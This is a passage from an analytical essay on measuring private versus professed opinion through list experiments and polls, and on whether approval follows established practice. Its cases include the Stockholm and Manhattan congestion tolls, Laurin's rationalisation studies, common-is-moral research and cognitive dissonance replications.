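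How much of the shortfall deflation can explain depends on the choice of placebo. According to a commentary in the Russian outlet IStories (2024), the later deflation was about 22% for Castro and Leonid Brezhnev, but only 12% for Pavel Grudinin, the runner-up in the 2018 presidential election. Deflation could explain Putin's entire shortfall if Castro and Brezhnev are the right comparison, but some of it may be pretence if Grudinin is. Grudinin is a doubtful placebo, according to the commentary, because people afraid to admit supporting Putin's opponent would lower the direct figure and make the deflation look smaller than it was.

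Blair and colleagues cite the World Values Survey of 2012–13, in which 93% of Chinese respondents said, when asked directly, that they supported the central government. They think all four conditions for misreporting plausibly hold in China too. But a list estimate well below 93% would not by itself show how many respondents were pretending, for the same reason as in Russia.

Deflation may also affect the averages across all 264 experiments. It lowers every list estimate, so it makes overstatement look larger and understatement look smaller. Suppose people overstate and understate by the same true amount, t, and deflation lowers the list estimates by d. Then the measured overstatement is t + d = 12 points and the measured understatement is t − d = 4 points, so t is 8 and d is 4. The two rows on authoritarian regimes give a similar result, with t at 11 and d at 3. A deflation of 4 points would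 also explain why people appeared to *over*report racial prejudice by 4 points.

This check is rough because the two groups of experiments cover different subjects and their true distortions may differ. Of the 166 experiments with enough information, 160 passed a statistical test for this kind of design problem, but with data this noisy, the test could easily miss a distortion of 4 points. If the rough figures are right, the typical gap for professed approval is closer to 8 points than to 12.

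### Populace's much larger gaps

The largest recent attempt to measure private opinion in America is Populace's *Social Pressure Index*. Populace, a think tank in Massachusetts, commissioned YouGov to conduct 19,879 online interviews in May and June 2024, including extra samples of Asian, Black and Hispanic Americans. It compared direct answers with list estimates for 64 statements. Some of the results, in percentages who agree, were:

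| Statement | Asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|
| We live in a mostly fair society | 37 | 7 |
| The government should restrict views deemed discriminatory or offensive | 26 | 5 |
| I trust the government to tell me the truth | 22 | 4 |
| Americans may have to resort to violence to save the country | 20 | 4 |
| The events of January 6, 2021 were an attack on democracy | 53 | 52 |
| Legal immigrants do more to help the country than hurt it | 64 | 64 |
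| Abortion should be legal in most cases | 55 | 63 |
| I support the Black Lives Matter movement | 48 | 58 |
| The Holocaust is a myth | 6 | 1 |

Journalists have treated the list estimates as what people really think. Axios' *America's secret opinions* (2024) reported that 42% of Democrats say they trust the media to tell the truth, but that 9% "really believe this". The 9% is the difference between two average counts, and "really believe" is a strong claim to base on it.

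The choice of topics explains some of the contrast with the academic studies. Populace asked mostly about political opinions, whereas many of the academic experiments dealt with prejudice or vote buying. The academic collection also stops in 2017, and Americans may have become more guarded since then. But both sets consist largely of topics that someone expected to be sensitive, so we can't dismiss Populace's gaps just because it chose sensitive topics. It matters more that the best-known gaps are the largest of 64. The 30-point gap on fairness is the biggest in the index, and several statements show almost no gap.

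Chance explains little of the gap in the national figures. Populace gives a margin of error of 1.2 points for its base sample of 7,144, which is correct for an ordinary percentage but too small for a list estimate. With the typical values that Blair and colleagues use, the margin would be about 4 points if Populace split the sample evenly between the two lists. Private support for restricting offensive speech might then be as low as 1% or as high as 9%, but it would still be far below the public figure of 26%.

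Chance is a bigger problem for small groups. Populace found that 83% of Jewish Americans said directly that the US should stand by Israel, against a list estimate of 64%, and inferred that they were under strong pressure to say so. If there were 200 Jewish respondents, a simple comparison of lists would have a margin of error of about 25 points, larger than the 19-point gap. The regression models Populace used for its subgroup estimates may have reduced the noise, but the inference remains shaky.

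The figures for the Holocaust statement imply that most of the Americans who call the Holocaust a myth are only pretending to believe it. It seems more likely that some respondents click through an online survey without reading it, or answer as a joke, than that younger people feel pressure to question the event, as Populace suggests they may. If a tenth of respondents choose between "agree" and "disagree" at random, a statement that nobody believes will still get 5% agreement.

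Careless answers could therefore account for perhaps 5 of the 21 points on offensive speech. A deflation as large as the one for Castro in 2015 would account for another 9, leaving 7 points of possible pretence, which is within the usual academic range. These deductions are guesses, since no one knows how careless Populace's respondents were or how much its lists understated agreement. Any large deflation must have varied from list to list, unless Americans hide far more support for abortion rights and Black Lives Matter than even Populace claims. Adding a placebo statement that nobody has reason to lie about to each list would help to show whether deflation varies.

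It is also unclear whether the direct answers were public. Respondents filled in an online form, with no interviewer in the room and probably no neighbour watching. On the social reference theory, respondents who trust the pollster have little reason to lie, so the large gaps are surprising. Some respondents may distrust the pollster or want to protect their self-image, but a list does not remove the second motive, because they still know which statements they counted. What people say to friends or employers could differ from their private views more than either of Populace's figures does.

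National averages can also hide pressures that work in opposite directions. When asked directly, 78% of Democrats said they supported Black Lives Matter, while the list-experiment estimate was 93%. Among Republicans, the figures were 20% and 6%. If the list estimates are right, Democrats understated their support and Republicans overstated theirs.

Populace's results also change between surveys. In 2022, 52% of men said directly that abortion should be legal in most cases, against a list estimate of 48%. In 2024 the direct figure was about 55% and the list estimate was over 60%, so the gap had reversed. Populace finished its 2022 interviews on June 8, a little over two weeks before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and the ruling may well have changed what men thought and what they felt free to say. But noise could also have produced at least part of the reversal.

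A 2025 follow-up surveyed about 3,000 people. Weigel (2025), in *Todd Rose knows your private opinions*, reports that 47% said they supported the work of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, while an estimated 37% supported it privately, a much more ordinary gap. An estimated 12% privately thought political violence might be necessary, up from 4% the year before. At these sample sizes, that rise is about as large as its margin of error, and the wording may have differed between surveys.

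Populace's founder, Todd Rose, told Weigel that its research had predicted Donald Trump's share of the 2024 popular vote to within half a point, six months in advance. This is his own account of a single success. Estimates of voting intentions can also be checked against an election result, but there is no official count of how many Americans think their society is fair.

### What people think others think

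People may also misjudge how widely others share a view, which can be easier to measure because researchers can ask them to guess. Populace asked respondents what they thought most people would say about each statement. On restricting offensive speech, its figure for perceived majority opinion was 32%, compared with 26% for direct answers and 5% for the list estimate. On whether society is mostly fair, the same three figures were 34%, 37% and 7%.

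The same pattern holds across the first 17 statements in the index, where the perceived figure differs on average by 4 points from the direct one and by 12 from the list estimate. Populace treats such differences as evidence of "collective illusions", meaning that people mistake what others say for what others believe. We would expect this pattern if the list estimates were right, since people can hear only what others say. But the figures would look the same if the direct answers were honest and the list estimates were too low. In that case, people would have a fairly accurate idea of what other Americans think.

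Evidence of misperception is therefore more convincing when it does not depend on a list experiment. In another Populace study, Americans ranked 61 possible ingredients of a successful life. They ranked being rich 45th for themselves but believed that other people would rank it first. In a study of national priorities, people ranked action on climate change third out of 55 aspirations but guessed that others would rank it 33rd.

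These gaps are too wide for many of the guesses to match what others would say, but the guesses could still be right about what others *want*. Someone may sincerely place wealth 45th because she likes to think of herself as unmaterialistic, while judging what her neighbours want by the cars they buy. If most people do this, their answers about themselves are too flattering, and their guesses about others may be more accurate.

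## Do people come to approve of a practice once it is established?

Support for the Stockholm toll rose by 19 points between the last survey before it began and the first one taken while drivers were paying it. A rise like that has four possible explanations. The practice may work better than people feared. People may rationalise it, judging it more favourably because they have to live with it. Approval may have become safer to express, so people who privately liked the idea all along now say so. Or the pollsters may have reworded the question or reached different people.

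Measured approval can rise after a norm is established for four reasons, and only one of them, rationalisation, would mean that the norm produces its own approval whatever its merits. Good results can also raise private endorsement, but they do so by giving people new information, and anyone who had that information beforehand could have approved then. Approval may also have become safer to express, or the poll may have changed, and in either case nobody's private view need have changed. A before-and-after study is more useful the more of these explanations it can rule out.

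### The days around a change

Researchers can largely rule out good results as the reason people approve of a new policy by surveying them just before and just after it starts, when they have had little time to see what it does. The psychologist Kristin Laurin did this three times in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018).

Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* describes a survey of San Francisco residents, recruited through Facebook advertisements, about the city's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Twenty-nine people answered the day before the ban took effect, and 50 answered the following week. The later group thought the ban less inconvenient and less of an infringement of people's rights.

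This is weak evidence. The two groups were different people, and a survey advertisement may attract more angry opponents just before a ban than a week into it. With groups of 29 and 50, two averages have to differ by nearly half a standard deviation to reach statistical significance, so the study could only have detected a fairly large effect. Large effects from small samples often shrink when the study is repeated. People may also have found out within the week that they could manage without bottled water.

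The Ontario study followed the same people over time, but it did not measure approval. In 2015 the province banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. Laurin asked 248 smokers what proportion of their smoking they did in various places, including those the ban would cover. She questioned 127 of them again two days before the ban and the other 121 two days after it. The first group gave much the same answers as they had originally. The second group said they had done less of their smoking in the forbidden places than they had originally reported.

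Laurin takes this as a sign that smokers adjusted their memories so that the law would seem less restrictive. That is plausible, but they might also have played down a newly illegal habit to look law-abiding. Or they may have judged their usual behaviour by the previous two days, when they had stayed off the patios. Even if they did adjust their memories, they could still have thought it a bad law.

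The third study, which Laurin preregistered, is the most informative. A nationally representative sample of 621 Americans described their attitudes to Donald Trump's presidency in December 2016, then shortly before and just after his inauguration in January 2017. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* reports that their attitudes were more positive after the inauguration than before it.

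Laurin followed the same people, so a change of sample can't explain the shift. It would also be hard to argue that support for Trump had only just become safe to express, because in experiments by Bursztyn and colleagues, the reluctance to be seen donating to an anti-immigration group disappeared once he had won the election, before Laurin's first survey. Good results don't seem to explain the shift either, since attitudes improved even among people who had wanted another candidate and among those who thought he performed badly at the inauguration.

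The improvement also appeared whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him. I put less weight on this result because it relies on people knowing why their views changed. Many Stockholm residents who came to support the toll did not report having changed their views.

Laurin's explanation is that people rationalise a state of affairs when it feels real to them, and that an event feels more real once it has happened. Participants said the presidency felt more real after the inauguration, and this seemed to account for the change in attitude. But she measured the feeling and the attitude at the same time, so warming to Trump may instead have made it easier to think of him as president. Because every American got the same president on the same day, there was also no comparison group to show whether opinion would have changed that week anyway.

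The effect may also be small or short-lived. Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* describes the change among people who viewed the presidency negatively as at least slight, and the last survey came within three days of the inauguration. Ordinary polls show little sign of such a change. In Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2024), Trump's favourability in New York State was 41% in December 2016 and 37% when he took office the next month. Around his second inauguration, it rose from 37% in December 2024 to 41% in February 2025, then fell to 38% by May. All of these movements are small enough to be chance. A panel that follows the same people can detect changes that separate polls would miss, and these polls cover only New York, but we would expect a large and lasting effect to show up in them.

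### An hour under a rule

None of Laurin's studies could assign people to live with or without the policy. Depoorter and Tontrup, in *Aspirational Laws in Action*, did this on a small scale in a bistro in Lower Saxony, soon after Germany had restricted smoking in public places. The state's law allowed an establishment with two rooms to permit smoking in one of them if it put up a sign. Smoking in the bistro's second room was therefore legal on days when the sign was up and illegal on days when it was down. The staff left ashtrays on the tables and never enforced the ban there, so guests smoked in the room whether or not the sign was up.

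The researchers randomly assigned three days to each rule. They timed how long non-smokers stayed, noted what they spent and interviewed them as they left.

On the days when smoking was legal, non-smokers in the second room stayed for an average of 66 minutes and spent €10.15. When it was illegal, they stayed for 54 minutes and spent about €6.80. Smoke can't explain why they left sooner, because a particle counter recorded about a quarter more of it when smoking was legal. These guests had chosen a smoky room and did not much mind the smoke, but they seem to have minded people breaking the rule.

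Their opinions did not change to match. On a scale from 1 to 7, non-smokers rated the importance of the ban's health protection at 2.57 when the ban was in force and 2.64 when it was not. The reported p-value of 0.58 implies a margin of error of about a quarter of a point on the difference, so the ban is unlikely to have raised the average by more than 0.2. That margin is a little too narrow, because the calculation treats each group of guests as independent when there were only three days under each rule and guests on the same day shared the same weather and crowd.

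The bistro also shows how a comparison without random assignment can mislead. In the main room, where the staff did enforce the ban, guests rated health protection at 2.91. Guests who disliked smoke had chosen that room to avoid it, so the difference between the rooms existed before they sat down and doesn't show that enforcement makes people value a smoking ban. The same problem arises whenever people can move to a place whose norms suit them. Approval would then seem to follow local practice even if nobody ever changed their mind.

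The result counts against the idea that people adopt a view simply because the law declares it. It counts less against Laurin, who thinks people rationalise what they feel stuck with, because guests who disliked the arrangements could move to the other room or go home, and a visit to a bistro is too short for anyone to need to rationalise its rules. Depoorter and Tontrup suggest that an unenforced law might take hold more slowly, through people who resent violations and press for enforcement or scold offenders. Compliance may spread this way even if the public never fully embraces the law's purpose.

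### Manhattan's toll

In January 2025 New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at peak hours. Supporters expected opinion to follow the Stockholm pattern, and at first glance it did. In December 2024, 29% of voters in the state supported Governor Kathy Hochul's plan and 51% opposed it. In May 2025, 39% wanted the toll to remain and 41% wanted it eliminated, according to Siena Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025). Among voters who took a side, support rose from 36% to 49%, a gain of 13 points, compared with 19 in Stockholm.

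Each survey had a margin of error of a little over four points, so a ten-point rise is unlikely to be chance, but the pollsters had changed the question. As Siena's pollster explained to NY1 (2025), in December they asked whether voters supported or opposed Hochul reinstating the $9 toll. From March onward, they first told respondents that Hochul said the toll was working, reducing traffic and raising money for public transport, and should remain, while President Trump called it an unfair tax on working commuters that should be eliminated. They then asked whether the toll should remain or be eliminated.

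That question differs in at least three ways. It includes an argument for each side, it is about ending the toll rather than starting it, and it links one answer to Trump, whom 59% of the same voters viewed unfavourably in May, compared with 46% for Hochul. Some Democrats who did not like the toll may have chosen the other answer because they opposed Trump.

| Date | Voters | Question | For | Against |
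|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | City (Quinnipiac) | Support or oppose | 42% | 52% |
| April 2024 | State (Siena) | Support or oppose | 25% | 63% |
| December 2024 | State (Siena) | Support or oppose the $9 plan | 29% | 51% |
| *January 2025* | | *The toll begins* | | |
| March 2025 | State (Siena) | Remain or be eliminated | 33% | 40% |
| March 2025 | City (Quinnipiac) | Support or oppose | 41% | 54% |
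| May 2025 | State (Siena) | Remain or be eliminated | 39% | 41% |
| June 2025 | State (Siena) | Remain or be eliminated | 37% | 44% |

The three Siena polls that used the new wording all came after the toll had started. Siena Research Institute reports that between March and June, the share who wanted to keep the toll and the share who wanted to end it each rose by four points, because fewer people were undecided. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. In the suburbs, from which many people drive into the city, voters favored ending the toll by 48% to 30% in March and by 58% to 29% in June.

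Quinnipiac University's pollsters consistently asked a plain question about support, and their results barely changed. Streetsblog NYC's *New Yorkers’ Opinion of Congestion Pricing* (2018) reported that about 40% of city voters said they supported such a toll whenever pollsters asked. Two months after the toll began, the figure was 41%. Streetsblog NYC (2025) nevertheless described the 13-point gap between opponents and supporters as narrowing, because Siena had found a 22-point gap in December. But Siena had surveyed the whole state, and the gap in Quinnipiac's own 2018 poll was only 10 points.

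A Morning Consult poll taken in the toll's first month shows how much the choice of question matters. Partnership for New York City's *Poll* (2025), a press release from a business group that favours the toll, announced that 59% of voters thought Trump should allow it to continue. But when the same pollsters asked city voters whether they supported the toll, only 37% said yes. The group presented the 37% as growth from the 32% that Siena had found in the city in December, but a five-point difference between subsamples from two pollsters could easily be chance.

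The 59% and the 37% describe different sets of voters, so we can't simply subtract one from the other. But Siena's polls suggest that city voters support the toll more than suburban voters do, so the difference among the same voters would probably be at least as large. It seems that many people neither supported the toll nor wanted Washington to stop it. Siena found something similar in May, when 46% said that Hochul was right to keep fighting the federal government over the toll, but only 39% wanted the toll to remain. A pollster who asks whether people support a policy before it begins, and whether they want to keep it afterwards, will therefore find a rise even if nobody has changed their mind.

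How much support appears to change also depends on the starting date. In April 2024, when the state planned to charge most drivers $15, amNewYork (2024) reported that 63% of voters were opposed. By December, opposition had fallen by 12 points, although no one had yet paid the toll. The lower price may account for some of that. Streetsblog NYC's *Poll* (2019) reports that 52% of New Yorkers across the state supported the idea in a Siena poll in 2019. Support therefore rises if measured from 2024, but falls sharply and then partly recovers if measured from 2019. Support in Stockholm also dipped as the toll drew near. Some of the rise after a policy starts may be a recovery from a low point just before it, when people can easily picture the costs but have not yet seen the benefits.

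The best evidence on New York comes from a panel of surveys that Yang (2025), in *Essays in the Economics of Transportation*, ran in the months before and after the toll began. Support for the toll rose from 38% to 41%. Yang designed the surveys to measure this change, so her result is more reliable than a comparison of Siena's two questions. It suggests that most of the apparent rise in the public polls came from differences between the polls rather than a change in opinion.

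Yang attributes at least part of the three points to people's growing familiarity with the policy. She also finds that voters' opinions seem to depend more on their beliefs about the toll than on their own experience of it. So rationalisation can explain very little, at least in the first months.

Before the toll began, the Association for Psychological Science used Laurin's work to predict that New York's motorists would come to view it at least slightly more charitably, however it affected their commute. The three-point rise fits that prediction, but the prediction was so modest that almost any rise would have. The rise also fits Yang's explanation, that people learned more about the policy.

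### Results and beliefs about results

The toll worked by the standard its designers set. amNewYork's *Congestion pricing* reports that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a fall of 11%, and that weekday traffic moved 4% faster. Early on, 47% of voters in the Morning Consult poll agreed that the toll had led to less traffic, and 24% disagreed. If good results were enough to win people over, support should have risen by more than three points.

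Some of the toll's advertised benefits are also less certain than its traffic figures. State officials credited it with a 22% drop in air pollution, but *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air* (Spangler, 2026) described a city report that found almost no statistically significant changes in measured pollution. If opinions depend on beliefs about the toll, as Yang suggests, a headline reporting either finding could change them even if air quality stayed the same.

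One result in the Morning Consult poll suggests that direct experience of the toll increases support for it. According to Partnership for New York City, people who drove into the zone at least a few times a week supported the toll by 66% to 32%, a wider margin than among people who often took public transport (47% to 45%). Frequent drivers pay the most, but they also gain the most from clearer roads. However, the poll has no earlier figure for the same drivers. Those who hated the toll may have stopped driving in, which would make the remaining drivers more supportive as a group, just as guests who disliked smoke gathered in the main room of the German bistro.

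Stockholm was very different, since support there jumped within four months and changes in beliefs about congestion did not explain the increase. Support seems to have followed the same course in London after 2003. Acadia Center's *Congestion Pricing* gives no polling figures for London, but says that opponents outnumbered supporters before the charge and that a majority eventually wanted to keep it.

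The difference may be partly due to the size of the benefit, since traffic in central London fell by 15–20%, noticeably more than in Manhattan. Politics may also play a part. In June 2025, New York's Democrats wanted to keep the toll by 51% to 30%, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted it removed. People who take their view of a toll from their party have no reason to change it just because the toll has started. In Stockholm the argument had died down by 2007, whereas New York's toll was less than six months old when Siena ran its June poll, and the federal government was still trying to end it.

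### Marriage and abortion

Opinions on marriage and abortion often rest on religious or moral conviction, so we might expect them to be harder to change than opinions on road pricing, which are central to few people's lives.

Tankard and Paluck found that after the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, people thought public support for it had grown, but their own attitudes had not changed. The Association for Psychological Science notes that the ruling shifted attitudes less than *Roe v. Wade* did, the 1973 decision that made abortion a constitutional right.

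The ruling changed what people thought others approved of (the injunctive norm) but not what they privately endorsed. Such a change makes approval safer to express, so a researcher who relied only on public statements could have mistaken the new candour for a change in private views.

Private views of same-sex marriage had been changing quickly for years before the Court ruled, so the finding does not show that they were fixed. When a court rules after public opinion has already shifted, fewer people are left to persuade.

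Abortion is the hardest case for the idea that approval follows the law. In June 2022 the Supreme Court removed the constitutional right to abortion when it overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Support for abortion rights then rose instead of falling. In Populace's surveys before and after the ruling, men's support for legal abortion rose on both the direct question and the list estimate, though noise could account for some of the increase. A draft of the ruling had leaked that May, before Populace finished its 2022 interviews, so the earlier figures may already include some of the reaction.

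Americans became more favourable to abortion rights in the year after the Court granted them in *Roe*, and again after it took them away. Adjustment to the legal status quo could explain at most one of these changes.

A defender of the adjustment theory could reply that the established practice was the availability of abortion, and that people rallied to it when the Court put it at risk. By 2022 abortion had been legal across the United States for 49 years, and most adults had grown up with it. *Dobbs* also left the matter to the states, many of which kept abortion legal, so the practice hardly changed for a large part of the population.

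This may be right, but if people can come to approve of either the old rule or the new one, the theory fits any result unless its defenders specify beforehand how long a practice must last before people adjust to it. A fairer test would track opinion for years in states that banned abortion and in states that did not. If people do adjust, support for legal abortion should eventually decline in the states with bans relative to the others. Researchers would also have to account for people moving between states and for opponents of a ban keeping quiet where it is popular.

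### What separates the cases

Whether people come to approve of a change may depend partly on whether they believe it will last. In two experiments, *Reactance Versus Rationalization* found that people who thought a restriction was certain to come into effect viewed it more favourably than a control group did, and placed less value on the freedom they were losing. People who were told that the same restriction was less than certain reacted in the opposite way.

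This fits several of the cases. The day before the January 2017 inauguration, no one doubted that Trump would become president, and Ontario's smokers could not expect the province to reverse its decision. By contrast, within weeks of the toll's start, New Yorkers heard their president promise to abolish it. After *Dobbs*, Americans who wanted abortion to be legal could still hope to win in their own states, so they had a reason to fight the ruling instead of accepting it.

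Stockholm does not fit this pattern, because support for its toll rose sharply while the toll was in force, even though it began as a trial with a referendum to follow and its future was very uncertain.

The strength of people's existing opinions better explains the Stockholm case. If many residents had simply taken their opinion of the toll from others, as Eliasson thought, that opinion would have been easy to change. By 2025 New Yorkers had been arguing about their toll for years, and the two parties had taken sides. Most Americans had made up their minds about abortion long before 2022. The Trump study fits this explanation less well, because almost everyone already had an opinion of him and attitudes still improved. But that improvement may have been slight, and Laurin did not measure whether it lasted beyond the week.

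## Why does approval tend to follow what is common?

Support for the Stockholm toll grew even among residents who thought it did nothing for traffic, so good results can't be the only reason that approval follows practice. Psychologists have proposed that people may infer a practice is right because many others follow it, or may want to believe that the society they depend on is a good one. People may also change their opinions after acting against them, or go along with a group to avoid standing out. All of these can happen at once in a real city, so researchers have mostly used experiments to isolate one mechanism at a time.

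### Inferring what is right from what is common

A visitor who sees everyone in a foreign town take off their shoes at the door will conclude that the residents approve of it, and she might also conclude that it is right. Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, ran nine experiments to test whether people draw this second conclusion. Participants watched other people play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and decides how much to keep and how much to invest for the whole group's benefit. After every round, the participants judged whether the players' choices were morally right and whether the players should lose money as punishment.

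Participants thought better of altruistic choices than of selfish ones, but they judged both to be more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players made them than when few did. How common selfishness was also affected whether participants would spend their own money to punish it, according to Karolinska Institutet's press release about the research, *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017). In the release, project leader Andreas Olsson said that concluding something is right because it is common relies on "flawed logic that confuses facts with moral values".

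That may be too harsh on the participants. Suppose four players receive $10 each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they invest and divides it equally among all four. If one player keeps her money while the other three invest theirs, she ends up with $25 and they end up with $15 each. If nobody invests, everyone ends up with $10. Keeping the money takes advantage of three people in the first case and nobody in the second, so it makes sense to judge it less harshly when it is common. But participants also thought better of altruism when it was common, even though a lone altruist sacrifices more, so commonness itself probably had some effect.

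Lindstrom and colleagues then simulated populations whose members judge behaviour by how common it is. This heuristic was enough to produce norms that are stable but can also change suddenly. The result weakens Ross and Wang's inference that sudden reversals reveal hidden views, because a norm can also collapse quickly when people sincerely approve of whatever most others do.

*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, by Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, reports six studies with 2,671 participants in total. Five of the studies measured how individuals changed their minds. Participants read short scenarios about behaviour such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals. They rated each on 100-point scales, with separate questions about what they thought and what they believed others thought. After a trivia quiz,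 they read and rated the scenarios again, this time with the added information that either 20% or 80% of the people present were behaving that way.

The table shows the average changes as effect sizes (d), which express a difference between two averages as a fraction of the standard deviation.

| What participants rated | After reading that 80% did it | After reading that 20% did it |
|---|---|---|
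| Whether most people would approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.01 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

Learning that a behaviour was common greatly changed what participants took the injunctive norm to be, but on average it did not change their own moral judgment. Deutchman and colleagues conclude that people think others' moral views are easier to sway than they really are. But the ratings could also have another explanation, because a participant who reads that 16 people out of 20 are cheating may infer that most of them never minded cheating.

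The average for people's own judgments also combines shifts in opposite directions. Participants judged unfair or unconventional behaviour to be more moral when they learned that it was common and less moral when they learned that it was rare. They judged harmful behaviour and matters of personal taste to be slightly less moral in both cases. The difference in people's own judgments between the 80% and 20% conditions was about 3 points larger for fairness than for harm, and about 6 points larger for convention than for harm. The same was true of their beliefs about what others approve of. Only their beliefs about what others find moral changed as much for harmful behaviour as for unfair behaviour.

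This only partly supports Bicchieri's distinction between social norms and moral convictions, because information about how common a behavior was also affected some of the ratings for stealing and mockery.

The table covers only behaviour that people tend to view negatively, because participants rated admirable behaviour so highly at the start that the ratings had little room to rise. The results also show the effect of just one sentence about a handful of imaginary people. Someone who lives for years among neighbours who all do the same thing gets much more information, and may also hear their reasons.

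Other experiments did find that commonness affects people's own judgments. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas saw this effect when they told participants how frequent a behaviour was. Their participants also tended to mix up what is common and what is moral when recalling what they had read. The results may differ because people already have firmer opinions on some topics than on others. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants read about other people's behaviour and found it more acceptable when more people engaged in it, but in the main experiment the effect was significant only for behaviour that was neither good nor bad. Few people have a settled view on how strangers should divide money in a laboratory, whereas nearly everyone has one on stealing a coworker's lunch. Eliasson's explanation of Stockholm, that many residents had no developed attitude to road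 pricing, fits this pattern.

The association between commonness and approval also appears in surveys outside the laboratory. Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues (2021), in *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*, analysed European Values Study answers from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries. Respondents rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes and having casual sex, on how common and how justified they were. People who thought a behaviour was more common tended to find it more justified, and each person tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought were more common. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a correlation of 0.84 between how common and how appropriate people thought 150 everyday behaviours were.

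Even a strong correlation between how common a behaviour is and how much people approve of it doesn't show that commonness affects approval. A man who thinks that everyone cheats on their taxes may excuse cheating for that reason. Or he may be a cheat himself, which gives him a motive to excuse cheating and also leads him to assume that others do it. When researchers compare different kinds of behaviour, approval may affect how common each one is, because people do less of what they and their neighbours condemn.

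The association was somewhat weaker among religious people. Eriksson and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that religious people are more likely to take their moral views from religious authorities. There may also be a statistical reason. If nearly all devout respondents answer that casual sex is never justified, there is little variation in their answers for beliefs about its frequency to predict.

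### Defending what exists

People may also have a motive to approve of the arrangements they live under, because thinking of one's society as unjust is unpleasant, especially if there is no way to leave it. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people want to see their social system as fair and legitimate, and that this can lead even people the system disadvantages to defend it. They called this system justification, and it could explain why a person approves of a practice without inferring anything from its popularity.

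In 2009, Aaron Kay and colleagues published four experiments testing the idea. In each, they tried to strengthen some participants' motivation to justify the system and then asked how things ought to be. These participants were more likely to treat the existing state of affairs as desirable, whether it concerned the distribution of political power, public funding or the small number of women in politics and business. Kay and colleagues called this tendency "injunctification". In the last experiment, these participants also thought worse of people who acted against the status quo.

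This design has an advantage over the surveys on commonness. If two groups know the same facts about an arrangement and differ only in how much they want to defend it, any difference in approval must come from something other than the facts. But nobody can observe the motive directly, and a manipulation that strengthens it may also change other things, such as how much people trust the institutions they are judging.

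The theory has done less well outside the laboratory. Jost and others had argued that disadvantaged people might sometimes defend a system more than the people who benefit from it, because they have more discomfort to relieve. Mark Brandt tested this in 2013 with survey data from more than 150,000 people in the United States and around the world. On average, disadvantaged people supported the system about as much as advantaged people, or more weakly. This result counts against the strongest version of the theory, but it doesn't settle whether most people have some wish to think well of their society. Chuma Owuamalam, Mark Rubin and Russell Spears also argue that members of a low-status group may support an unequal system because they hope their group will rise within it. Group interest would then explain their support without a separate motive to defend the system.

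Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall think that people can favour the status quo without being motivated to defend a political order. In experiments with Jennifer Pattershall, they found that people treat the mere existence of something as a sign that it is good, and a long existence as a stronger sign. Participants rated acupuncture more favourably the older the researchers said it was. They also preferred works of art and a food when they believed them to be older, and a motive to defend a political order would not explain the preference for the food.

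For acupuncture, at least, it seems reasonable to infer quality from age, since patients have had longer to abandon an old treatment that doesn't work. Eidelman and his colleagues argue that their designs count against this explanation, and it does seem less plausible for natural objects, which participants also found more attractive when they thought they were older. If a liking for old things were the main reason approval grows, approval should build gradually over decades, but support for Stockholm's toll jumped within months.

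### Acting against one's own attitudes

Motorists who opposed the Stockholm toll still had to pay it if they drove into the city. According to Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict with each other or with their actions, and they look for a way to relieve it. They can't undo what they have already done, so they often change their attitudes to match. This resembles the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, except that people in this situation are adjusting to something they have done.

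The most common test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which researchers get people to argue for something they oppose. They remind some participants that they are free to refuse and instruct the others to go ahead. On the standard account, only those who chose freely need to change their attitude, because the others can blame the experimenter for the inconsistency. In 1983 Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a very large effect of this kind, with a d of 2.40, but they had only ten people in each group.

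Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with improvements in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822. In nearly all laboratories, the topic was an increase in tuition fees at the students' own university. Two groups listed arguments in favour of the increase, supposedly for a university committee. A third group suggested other topics for the committee to consider. Most students had stated their opinion of the increase at least a week earlier. All scales in the table run from 1 to 9.

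| Group | Felt free to refuse | Support afterwards | Change from earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued in favour, reminded they could refuse | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued in favour, simply instructed | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded they could refuse | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Reminding students that they could refuse made them feel freer but had no detectable effect on their attitudes (d = −0.03, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.04). Students who argued for the increase by choice became more supportive as a result, by roughly half a point on the scale compared with students who wrote about other topics (d = 0.26), but they remained firmly opposed. Their attitudes had shifted by one point since the earlier survey, and those of the students who wrote about other topics had shifted by about half a point.

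The half-point difference is compatible with dissonance if inconsistency alone can produce it, even when people don't choose which side to argue. But the students may instead have persuaded themselves, since someone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees may find one convincing. Students who argued in favour did report more discomfort and inner conflict than those who wrote about other topics, as dissonance theory predicts. However, among those who had chosen to argue in favour, the students who reported the most discomfort supported the increase least. This is some evidence against the idea that discomfort drives the change, though changing their minds may have relieved the students' discomfort.

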